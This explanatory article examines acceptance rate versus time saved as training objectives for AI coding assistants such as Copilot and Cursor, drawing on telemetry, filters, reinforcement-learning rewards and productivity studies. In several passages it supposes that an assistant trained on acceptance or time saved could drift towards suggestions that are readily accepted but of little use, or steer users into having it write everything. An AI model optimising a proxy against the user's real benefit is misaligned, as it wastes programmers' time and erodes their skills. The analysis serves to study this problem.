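# Suggestion acceptance and time saved as objectives for AI coding assistants

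## How coding assistants learn from accepted and rejected suggestions

An AI coding assistant is software, built on a large language model, that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. For example, when a programmer types the first line of a function that averages a list of numbers and then pauses, the assistant might show a possible remainder of the function in grey text after the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion and turns it into ordinary code in the file, while typing anything else rejects it and makes it disappear. The programmer probably doesn't give the keystroke much thought.

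Companies that run coding assistants count accepted and rejected suggestions to judge whether a new version is better. They also use these choices to predict when a suggestion is worth showing, and in some products they train the model on them directly. Programmers usually want something else from an assistant, most obviously to finish their work sooner. The suggestions they accept will often be the ones that save them time. How much the exceptions matter depends on how common they are and how hard the company pushes for acceptance.

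### What the log contains

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the data recorded by the August 2022 version of Copilot, the coding assistant from GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. Each time Copilot showed a suggestion, and each time the programmer accepted or rejected one, it stored the event, the time within the session, the suggestion, and the prompt, which is the surrounding code that Copilot had sent to the language model. Over two weeks, 535 Copilot users at Microsoft who were writing Python were shown 168,807 suggestions and accepted about one in five. The fraction of shown suggestions that programmers accept is called the acceptance rate.

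Accepting a suggestion is a definite act, but products mostly infer rejection from the absence of acceptance, and their rules differ. Copilot treated continued typing as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public reproduction of one company's training method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) counted a rejection when the user requested another suggestion or was inactive for thirty seconds. A user who looks at a suggestion for fifteen seconds without acting has therefore rejected it under the RLinf rule but not yet under the other. A programmer who learns the name of a useful function from a suggestion and then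 types a better version is also logged the same way as one who never read it.

The first gap in the record of accepted and rejected suggestions is that it doesn't show whether the programmer read the suggestion at all. Mozannar and colleagues tried to estimate the size of this gap with data from an earlier study, in which 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. They chose from twelve activities, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without these labels and 83.6% of the time with them. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it means that acceptance depends in good part on the programmer's situation rather than on the suggested code.

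The log also doesn't record what the programmer would have written without the suggestion, or how long that would have taken. Better measurement would help only partly, because knowing whether a suggestion saved time requires comparing how long the programmer took with how long the same person would have taken to write the same code without it, and only one of those can be observed. A randomised experiment can estimate the average difference across many people, but not the difference for a single suggestion.

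Some products keep tracking suggested code after the programmer accepts it. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a study of Copilot's users, lists what the editor extension records: when a suggestion might be appropriate, when one is shown, when one is accepted, how many characters it contains, and whether the accepted text is still there, unchanged or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. This last measure, called persistence, is useful because a programmer who accepts wrong code spends time reading it and then deleting it, even though it was logged as a success when they pressed Tab.

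Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* (2022), which reverse-engineered the extension, found that Copilot made similar checks and also captured the code around a suggestion's location thirty seconds after the programmer accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, this snapshot is the best evidence in the data of what the programmer wanted instead, although Thakkar thought thirty seconds was a short time for code to settle. After an acceptance, the snapshot contains the suggestion itself, so it doesn't show what the programmer would otherwise have written.

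### Why companies settled on acceptance

Acceptance is an attractive proxy, or measurable stand-in, for a suggestion's usefulness because it takes no effort to collect, arrives within seconds and exists for every suggestion a user sees. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports more than 400 million requests a day to the suggestion model in Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Measuring time takes more effort. One randomised experiment by GitHub, which Mozannar and colleagues cite, timed 95 people writing a web server. It produced an estimate for Copilot as a whole on one task, but couldn't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

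Running the code works well as a training signal for larger programming tasks, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. But a suggestion at the cursor is often half a line or the middle of a loop. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that such fragments usually cannot run on their own, so researchers who train completion models tend to use other proxies, such as similarity to code that a person has already written. Acceptance doesn't require a reference answer, as those proxies do, and it comes from somebody who knows what the code is for.

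So the choice was reasonable, but it assumes that a system does more good the more it contributes to the programmer's code, which *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* calls "not obvious". Two short accepted suggestions may or may not be worth more than one long one. Stopping to review a suggestion may also break the programmer's concentration, whether or not they accept it.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Mozannar and colleagues raise it as a concern about their own system, which hides suggestions that programmers are unlikely to accept, and write that "acceptance rate is no exception".

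### Watching, filtering and training

Companies track acceptance as a statistic, use it to filter which suggestions programmers see, and use it as a reward for training the model. Each use is riskier than the one before because acceptance has more influence over the product.

The mildest use of acceptance data is to monitor it. *Mellum* (2025), on the completion model of the editor company JetBrains, reports acceptance rate alongside the ratio of completed code, which is the share of characters in the editor that came from completion. Companies mostly use such figures in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one by randomly assigning some users or requests to each. GitHub sends a small percentage of real requests to its most promising new models and tracks how often programmers accept suggestions, how often they hide them, and how long the model takes to respond. If acceptance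 is a poor guide, monitoring it misleads the people who read the figures but doesn't change the suggestions.

Using a chart of results to choose between models is already a form of optimisation, though it is slow and done by hand. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one of its features. It once went through nearly thirty over a summer before a later one did well enough in A/B testing to replace the version in use. GitHub also looks at other numbers and has its staff try the models in their daily work first, which matters a good deal.

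A coding assistant can use a filter, a small separate model that estimates the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, and show nothing when the chance is low. Thakkar found one in Copilot in 2022. It computed a score from eleven features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot didn't call the language model when the score fell below 15%.

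A filter that hides mostly suggestions the programmer would reject raises the acceptance rate of those that remain. If a programmer would accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter hides 46 they would reject and four they would accept, the rate rises from 30% to 52% (26 of 50). The programmer has 46 fewer interruptions but loses four suggestions they would have taken, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how those compare. Al Awad and colleagues report a similar rise, from 18.4% to 34.2%, with a filter that used only behaviour such as typing speed and pauses, not the code. Their study had nine regular users and compared the periods before and after the filter was introduced, so part of the rise may have other causes.

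De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more careful test from JetBrains in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. They note that programmers accept only 31% of the completions they see. They trained classifiers on past behaviour, counting Tab as a positive example and ignoring the text or pressing Escape as a negative one, and ran A/B tests on real users. A classifier that filtered finished suggestions raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%, but with only 157 to 278 users per language, the drop was not statistically significant. A second classifier, which decided whether to generate a suggestion at all, was tested on about 3,500 users. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes.

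The two main quality measures at JetBrains moved in opposite directions under the same change. Developers may or may not have needed the lost completions. Neither measure includes time, and de Moor and colleagues leave open the period over which to measure a gain in productivity. The advantage of a filter is that at worst it withholds useful suggestions, because it cannot change what the model writes.

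In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the training software gives it a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Cursor trains its Tab model this way, rewarding accepted suggestions and penalising rejected ones. Jackson and colleagues explain that the method needs fresh data from the version being adjusted, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their keystrokes, updates the model and releases it again. When they described the process, each round took between an hour and a half and two hours.

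In this arrangement, the algorithm changes the model in whatever way raises the reward, which can involve the content of a suggestion, its length, or the point at which it stops. If programmers readily accept some kind of suggestion but gain little from it, training will tend to make it more common even though no engineer proposed it, and the altered model will produce the next round of data. GitHub encountered this difficulty early. Its *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate it could get and later added other measures.

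The RLinf experiment gives some idea of how much training can raise a score. Its developers lacked enough real users, so they had another language model grade each completion from 0 to 10 instead of relying on programmers to accept or reject it. A small model's average grade on held-out examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a related model about twenty times larger that had not received this training. Because the same grader supplied both the training signal and the final grades, the result is better evidence that training raises the score it targets than that the code became more useful.

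### Assistants in 2026

More data on how users respond to suggestions is becoming available for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on interaction data from individual Copilot subscribers and free users unless they opted out. Business customers are exempt. The data GitHub may collect includes outputs that users accept or modify. To justify the change, the company said that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees had brought improvements "including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". GitHub thus uses acceptance both as training data and as evidence that training on user data works.

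Coding assistants now do more than inline completion, their original form, which suggests how to continue the code in grey text at the cursor. Next-edit prediction proposes a change to existing code, possibly some lines away. For example, after the programmer renames a variable in one place, the assistant offers to rename it in the next. Agents take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps, changing whole files and running commands.

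JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led with 39% of developers, ahead of Copilot at 21%, OpenAI's Codex at 16% and Cursor at 12%. Truell writes in *The third era of AI software development* that Cursor had about two and a half times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by 2026.

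*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses feedback from users to train its agent model, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. Users rarely accept or reject an agent's work with a single Tab press, so Cursor bases rewards on other behaviour, such as whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It uses real people because a training environment can reproduce the computer on which the agent runs its commands much more faithfully than it can reproduce the person giving the instructions.

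Each of these judgments also covers more code than a Tab press did. According to Cursor's own index, the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled over 2026, and the median pull request, a set of changes a developer proposes adding to a project, more than doubled in size. The company learns less about any one line when a developer approves a larger pull request.

Inline completion is still the easiest place to study the problem, because it involves one suggestion, one keystroke and a few seconds of the programmer's attention. Companies have also published more about what they optimise there than in any other area. Suppose an assistant could predict perfectly which suggestions a programmer will accept, and chose what to show on that basis alone. Would it show the same suggestions as an assistant that maximised the programmer's time saved?

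## What it means for a suggestion to save time

Comparing these two assistants requires an exact definition of time saved. Mozannar and colleagues call it suggestion utility, written δ (delta). It is the average time a programmer would take to finish a piece of code if the assistant showed nothing, minus the average time if it showed the suggestion. An assistant built only to save time would show a suggestion if and only if δ is above zero.

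### The definition term by term

Take a programmer who has paused partway through a function. If the assistant shows nothing, they write the rest themselves, which takes the writing time, W. If it shows a suggestion, they first spend some checking time, V, reading and judging it. With probability P they accept it, and then spend the editing time, E, repairing whatever is wrong. With probability 1 − P they reject it and write the code after all, which takes a time Wᵣ. There may also be a waiting time, τ, while the language model produces the suggestion. Waiting counts only if the programmer has stopped for it, since somebody who is still typing loses nothing by the delay. Together these give:

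δ = W − V − P × E − (1 − P) × Wᵣ − τ

All the times are averages for a given piece of code, suggestion and programmer's state of mind. State of mind matters because a programmer who already had the suggested line in mind can check it at a glance, while one who was thinking about something else has to stop and work out what it does.

Suppose a programmer would take 40 seconds to write the code, whether or not they first reject a suggestion. Waiting for the suggestion takes 1 second, checking it takes 6, editing it if accepted takes 10, and the chance of acceptance is one half. With the suggestion, the programmer takes on average 1 + 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 32 seconds, so the expected time saved, δ, is 8 seconds. The programmer saves 23 seconds when they accept and loses 7 when they don't. If the chance of acceptance were only one in five, δ would be −1 second. The break-even acceptance probability,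 at which showing the suggestion makes no difference on average, lies between these two values.

The definition keeps Wᵣ separate from W because a rejected suggestion can still change how the programmer writes the code. If reading it reminds them of the right function and cuts the remaining writing from 40 seconds to 30, they save 3 seconds overall, even though the suggestion is logged as a failure. An accepted suggestion can also lose time. If the repairs take 45 seconds instead of 10, the programmer finishes 12 seconds later than they would have without the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues simplify their analysis by assuming that a rejected suggestion gives no help, and they list this as one of its limitations.

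Very short suggestions can save little time. Among the suggestions least likely to be accepted according to their model's predictions, Mozannar and colleagues found one cluster of single punctuation marks and another of endings for words the programmer was already typing, such as the last letters of "diagonal()". They suspect that the distraction caused by the word endings outweighed the keystrokes saved. If W is about one second, almost any checking time makes δ negative.

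The writing and editing times also include any time the programmer spends on later suggestions, because the assistant keeps running. "Without the suggestion" therefore means without this particular one. If the assistant would offer the same line a moment later, when the programmer is ready for it, hiding it now adds almost no time. So δ depends on the whole assistant as well as the suggestion, and a change to the model can alter δ even for suggestions that stay the same.

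Mozannar and colleagues build on work by Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's four authors. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) used expected utility to decide when software should act and when it should leave the work to the person. On this view, software should interrupt somebody only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. A simpler design would let programmers ask for each suggestion with a keyboard shortcut. Mozannar and colleagues object that programmers can only ask at the right moments if they know what the assistant is good at, which may take long practice, and that stopping to ask can also break their concentration.

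### Why it is hard to measure

The log can at best show how long the programmer's actual actions took. The unaided writing time, W, is counterfactual because once the suggestion is on the screen, nobody can observe how long the programmer would have taken without it.

Randomised trials solve this problem only for a whole task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmers with Copilot finished GitHub's web-server task 55.8% faster than those without. Later trials, including METR's, give very different figures for other programmers and tasks. But a company that wants to train on δ needs a value for each suggestion.

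Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time, the easiest of the time terms to predict, from the code and the suggestion. They defined it as the time from when a suggestion appeared to when the programmer accepted or rejected it. Their best model reached an R² of 0.13, meaning it explained 13% of the variation in checking time, which was not much better than guessing the median every time. They expected editing and writing time to be even harder to predict, so they restricted their method to the probability of acceptance, the one remaining quantity they could estimate well.

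The paper that defined δ used acceptance instead because δ couldn't be computed. That was a sensible engineering decision given the available data, but it means that the paper's filter, and others like it, depend on an assumed relationship between acceptance and time that can't be checked using the log.

### What programmers do between keystrokes

The log records events, such as a press of Tab, but not what the programmer does between them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what programmers do in that time in *Reading Between the Lines*, the study in which labels from 21 programmers improved the prediction of acceptance.

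The participants were recruited at Microsoft. Eleven had never used Copilot before, and nearly all worked in Python. Each received one of eight programming tasks, such as writing a simple machine-learning model or adding a feature to existing code. They had up to 20 minutes and took about 12 on average. The researchers presented the instructions as images so that nobody could paste them in as a prompt. Immediately after the task, participants watched a recording of their own screen, split into segments at each logged event, and gave each segment one of twelve labels, for a total of 3,137 labels.

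In the published version of the study, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report the average share of a session that participants spent on each activity. The activities in the first five rows exist only because of the assistant.

| Activity | Share of session |
|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% |
| Writing a prompt to get a suggestion | 11.6% |
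| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
| Accepting a suggestion to check later | 1.4% |
| Writing new code | 14.1% |
| Debugging or testing | 11.3% |
| Thinking about what to write | 10.9% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% |
| Editing their own code | 4.3% |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% |
| Not thinking about the code | under 0.1% |

Participants thus spent just over half of their time dealing with suggestions, and more time checking them than writing new code. There was no comparison group without Copilot, so we can't tell whether they lost time overall. Somebody who spends six minutes on suggestions may have avoided ten minutes of typing. But V and E are large enough to decide the sign of δ in many cases, and an objective that leaves them out, as acceptance does, ignores about a third of the programmer's session.

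Participants did a good part of their checking after pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. Sometimes they accepted a suggestion to make it easier to read, because the editor colours ordinary code but shows suggestions in grey. Copilot also often suggested a class or function one line at a time, and a line might refer to something it hadn't yet suggested, so the programmer had to accept several lines before there was enough to judge. When participants put off checking in this way, they checked the code immediately after accepting it 53% of the time. When Mozannar and colleagues added this later checking to the time before acceptance, the average for these suggestions rose from 3.3 seconds to 15.2. Even when participants had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again afterwards 19% of the time.

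A suggestion that spares the programmer ten seconds of writing saves about seven seconds if checking it takes 3.3 seconds, but loses about five if checking takes 15.2. The gap between these two checking times also casts doubt on the times in Copilot's log, which end at the keystroke. The model with an R² of 0.13 predicted times that left out some of the checking, so a better model of the same times would not have given a good estimate of V.

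Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Both kinds count equally towards the acceptance rate. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend measures such as persistence.

The labels also give information about the "state of mind" in the definition. They made acceptance much easier to predict, even for programmers who were not in the model's training data. Some of that improvement arises because participants chose the labels while watching what they had gone on to do, and one of the twelve labels, accepting a suggestion to check later, more or less implies the answer. Only 61 labels were of that kind, so they can't account for most of the gain. Participants also accepted only 12% of suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about what to write, and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing a prompt.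 These suggestions may have been good code that arrived at a bad time. A distracted programmer probably also takes longer to check a suggestion, so leaving out the programmer's state of mind is likely to make estimates of time less accurate, as well as predictions of acceptance.

### Costs that arrive after the code is written

Even an exact measurement of δ would be a proxy, because δ only counts time until the programmer has finished the piece of code. Mozannar and colleagues call time an incomplete measure of the cost of programming, and note that their study didn't capture longer-term problems such as security holes in accepted code. When a suggestion is half a line long, these harms are usually too small to matter. They matter more when an agent writes whole files, or when a company trains on a huge number of suggestions, because training can then make slightly harmful habits common.

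Later bugs are the most obvious omission. A suggestion that saves twenty seconds now and causes an afternoon of debugging next month has a positive δ if measurement stops today. The best recent evidence on this from a single company is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers mostly used Cursor at first and later Claude Code, so the results describe agents more than inline completion. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

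The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly over the same period. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is somewhat reassuring, but these measures cover the problems that teams notice soonest. The data would not include a defect that surfaces after six months, or code that works but that nobody can safely change.

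Measuring time over months would capture much of the harm from a bug, provided that the measure included the time of whoever fixed it. But the measure would be much less useful for training, because many other changes would have affected the same code by then, making it hard to tell which suggestion was responsible. It would also leave out the harm to customers whose data leaks through a security hole, because it would count only the development team's time.

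A suggestion that saves a developer time can also take time from the person who reviews the code. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews went from covering about a fifth of pull requests to more than four fifths.

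Tracking the code's author for longer would capture only the part of this burden that delays the author. After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable others by the same author. Capturing the rest requires measuring other people's time too. Even a total of everyone's hours would miss something important, because the firm coped largely by having people review less of the code. If skipping those reviews does harm, it will show up later as bugs or as code that nobody on the team understands. Other organisations seem to have spent more time on review instead. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI-written software, cites team records in which review time rose by 441%.

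### What the programmer learns

Programmers learn to write code, and to judge other people's code, by writing it themselves. A suggestion can save time on a task by removing the part that would have taught them something. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

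InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything were the fastest, at about 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took about 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average of those without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the figures can't show that one way causes better learning. But they illustrate a risk of using time saved as a target, because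 an assistant rewarded for minutes saved on the task could learn to steer people towards having it write everything, even if they learn less.

Shen and Tamkin expect autocomplete to do more damage than chat, because the programmer doesn't even have to compose a question. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The evidence on AI and learning is also mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use AI while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. These students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a later test without AI, and the gain remained a week later. But writing an essay about a subject differs from making a program work, and an assistant may help people learn when it explains things but not when it does the task for them.

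There is less evidence about effects over several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for the main student programming competitions. The study is observational, and people may turn to AI more often because their progress has stalled.

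A programmer who loses skill will be slower next year, but whether a longer horizon accounts for this depends on what the company adds up. Suppose the programmer in the worked example relies on the assistant for a year and then needs 60 seconds to write the code unaided instead of 40. If nothing else changes, their average time with the suggestion rises from 32 seconds to 42. But δ also rises, from 8 seconds to 18, because it is defined by comparison with what this programmer could do alone today. Adding up δ over the year would therefore count their loss of skill as a growing benefit.

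A measure that avoided this would have to compare a year with the assistant to a year without it, starting from the same level of skill. That comparison is possible in an experiment but not with a product's usage data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that usage records are enormous but mostly show people using skills they already have, while controlled studies can show new skills forming but only in small groups.

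### Which tasks programmers take on

The definition of δ assumes that the programmer will write the same code either way. In practice, people use AI to start projects they would otherwise have skipped. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the increase in pull requests after AI adoption was largest among managers, who had shipped little code before. Suppose a manager spends one hour with an assistant building an internal tool that would have taken five hours to write unaided. By the definition, the assistant has saved four hours. But if the manager would not have built the tool without AI, they have spent an extra hour, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how useful the tool is.

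In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the additional coding leads to finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. People who used autocomplete together with the later kinds of agent made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install). Autocomplete alone was associated with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases. Adopters weren't a random group, although before adoption their activity had followed the same trend as their matches' activity.

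Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work between writing code and releasing it. People have to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the product is ready, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In their model, even unlimited free code would raise final output by only a limited amount as long as people still did the later steps. Time saved writing code therefore doesn't shorten delivery by the same amount.

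The number of new applications rose in three of four online marketplaces from the middle of 2025 and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Perhaps the additional applications weren't very good, or perhaps people need longer to discover them. The data don't show which.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve this problem, because the answer still depends on what the programmer would have done without the assistant. A programmer with an assistant may work as many hours in a year as before but produce different things. The total time saved is then zero, and any benefit comes from the value of what they made.

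## When predicted acceptance is a good guide to showing a suggestion

To decide whether to show a suggestion, we only need to know whether δ is above zero. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the chance of acceptance is enough to determine this. Every suggestion has a break-even acceptance probability, P*. Showing the suggestion saves time on average if the programmer's chance of accepting it is above P*, and wastes time if it is below. This is the best argument for using acceptance as a proxy, since it is the one quantity in the definition of δ that companies can predict fairly well.

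### Deriving the break-even probability

The proof starts from the definition of δ:

δ = W − V − P × E − (1 − P) × Wᵣ − τ

Suppose a rejected suggestion gives no help, so the programmer then takes just as long to write the code as they would have without it. Wᵣ is then equal to W, and part of the writing time cancels out:

δ = P × (W − E) − (V + τ)

The programmer spends the checking and waiting time, V + τ, whatever they decide. If they accept, they get back W − E, which is the writing they avoid minus the repairs they make. Setting δ to zero and solving for P gives the break-even probability:

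P* = (V + τ) / (W − E)

In the earlier example, the programmer needed 40 seconds to write the code, 6 to check the suggestion, 10 to edit it and 1 to wait for it. P* is therefore 7/30, or about 23%. That is why showing the suggestion saved time when the chance of acceptance was 50% and lost time when it was 20%.

Another way to write the equation is δ = (W − E) × (P − P*). If several suggestions take equally long to check, repair and write, the one that the programmer is most likely to accept also saves the most time. Ranking such suggestions doesn't require measuring these times, which are needed only to decide how likely acceptance must be for a suggestion to be worth showing.

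P* is low when a suggestion is quick to check and would take a long time to write. It can also exceed 100%. A closing bracket that takes one second to type and 1.5 seconds to check has a P* of 150%, so the assistant shouldn't show it even to someone who is certain to accept it.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that programmers either accept or reject each suggestion, that repairing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion gives no help.

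Treating every response as an acceptance or a rejection is mostly harmless. Copilot also let programmers browse alternative suggestions, but Mozannar and colleagues found that they did so less than 1% of the time. A bigger simplification is that "reject" covers programmers who read a suggestion and decide against it as well as those who keep typing without noticing it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft's Copilot and editor teams, counts explicitly dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones. The formula still works if V is the average over both cases. But a programmer who easily ignores grey text has a V close to zero, and therefore a much lower P* than one who stops to read every suggestion.

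The assumption that rejected suggestions give no help can be wrong in either direction. Without it, the formula becomes:

P* = (V + τ + Wᵣ − W) / (Wᵣ − E)

If reading a rejected suggestion cuts the remaining writing from 40 seconds to 30, P* in the example falls from 23% to −15%. The assistant should then show the suggestion however unlikely the programmer is to accept it. If a wrong suggestion instead misleads the programmer, so that the writing takes 45 seconds, P* rises to 34%. The cut-off changes in both cases, but a higher chance of acceptance still favours showing the suggestion.

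Predicted acceptance is a worse guide if repairing a suggestion takes longer than writing the code. Take a suggestion that needs 3 seconds to check and 50 to repair, for code that the programmer could have written in 30. Ignoring waiting time, δ is −3 − 20P. The programmer loses 3 seconds if they are sure to reject the suggestion, an average of 13 if they accept half the time, and an average of 21 if they accept nine times out of ten. The suggestions most likely to be accepted therefore waste the most time. The formula again gives a P* of −15%, but dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the suggestion should be shown only if P is below −15%, which is impossible. Software that applied the rule without reversing the inequality would always show the suggestion.

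A programmer who sees at once that a suggestion will be slow to repair can delete it and start again, which limits the time lost. Programmers probably lose the most time when the code looks right and the fault takes a while to appear. They do part of their checking after pressing Tab, so a high chance of acceptance doesn't rule these cases out.

### A reward that sets a threshold

Even when all three assumptions hold, somebody has to choose the cut-off. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor does so with a simplified version of the reward for its Tab model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then:

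0.75 × P − 0.25 × (1 − P) = P − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. The threshold depends on the rewards chosen. For example, it would be 10% with rewards of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one.

Cursor doesn't need to estimate P with a separate program. Jackson and colleagues presume that training gives the model some internal estimate of whether P exceeds 25%. They also stress that even a perfect model should sometimes show nothing, because the code so far may not contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next.

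Rewarding acceptance in this way differs from maximising the acceptance rate. Suppose three possible suggestions have a 90%, 50% and 30% chance of acceptance. Showing only the first gives an expected acceptance rate of 90%, while showing all three gives 57%. But Cursor's simplified reward is higher for showing all three (0.95 in total, compared with 0.65), because every suggestion above the threshold adds to the total. A company that maximised the acceptance rate would keep raising the threshold until the assistant hardly ever showed a suggestion.

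Outside programming, *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested software that predicts a user's next steps in a spreadsheet. When the software attempted a prediction after every action, it saved 22.3% of the user's actions, with an acceptance rate of only 20.0%. When it attempted predictions less often, the acceptance rate rose to 36.5%, but the share of actions saved fell to 9.8%. Choosing the setting with the higher acceptance rate would therefore have saved less than half as many actions. However, this measure counts actions rather than time, and it leaves out the time a person would spend reading the extra predictions.

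### Why one threshold doesn't fit every suggestion

Comparing the simplified reward, P − 0.25, with δ = (W − E) × (P − P*) makes its assumptions visible. The two lead to the same decisions if P* is 25% for every suggestion. In other words, accepting a suggestion must always save four times as long as checking and waiting for it takes. In practice P* varies, so a fixed threshold makes mistakes in both directions, as these two invented cases show (with no waiting time):

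| | Body of a short function | End of a line |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time (W) | 30 s | 4 s |
| Editing time (E) | 6 s | 0 s |
| Checking time (V) | 3 s | 2 s |
| Break-even probability (P*) | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance of acceptance | 20% | 40% |
| Decision at a 25% threshold | Hide | Show |
| Time saved by showing it | 1.8 s | −0.4 s |

The threshold hides a suggestion that would have saved time and shows one that wastes it. The mistake on the longer suggestion loses more time because there is more code to write. A policy with a single threshold therefore tends to favour small, safe suggestions over larger ones that are riskier but more valuable.

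Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there. Including size should help the reward track time saved, since longer code usually takes longer to write. But twenty lines of routine set-up code may take less thought than one tricky condition, and longer suggestions take longer to check. Jackson and colleagues don't give the full formula, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reward tracks time saved.

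Mozannar and colleagues mention a cautious option, setting a fixed threshold below the lowest value that P* ever takes. Such a threshold hides only suggestions that would have wasted time. But this lowest value may be close to zero. If a programmer can check a suggestion in half a second and save a minute by accepting it, P* is under 1%, and a threshold that low hides almost nothing. Any threshold high enough to hide more than a few suggestions will probably hide some that would have saved time.

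Prediction errors add to the problem. Mozannar and colleagues describe their acceptance model as well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often programmers accept suggestions. Those probabilities were off by an average of ten percentage points. That is respectable for many purposes, but it's as large as the gap between Copilot's old 15% threshold and the 25% in Cursor's example.

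### Hiding half of Copilot's suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues call their filter conditional suggestion display from human feedback, or CDHF. It uses two models to avoid generating suggestions that it would then hide. Before Copilot generates anything, the first model uses the code and the recent session to decide whether to show a suggestion. If it is confident enough either way, its decision stands. Otherwise, Copilot generates a suggestion, and the second model takes that suggestion into account when deciding whether to show it.

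CDHF sets its thresholds without estimating P*. Its operators choose what share of hidden suggestions must be ones programmers would have rejected, such as 95%, and an optimiser looks for the thresholds that hide the most suggestions while meeting that requirement. The programmer could still call up a hidden suggestion with a keyboard shortcut.

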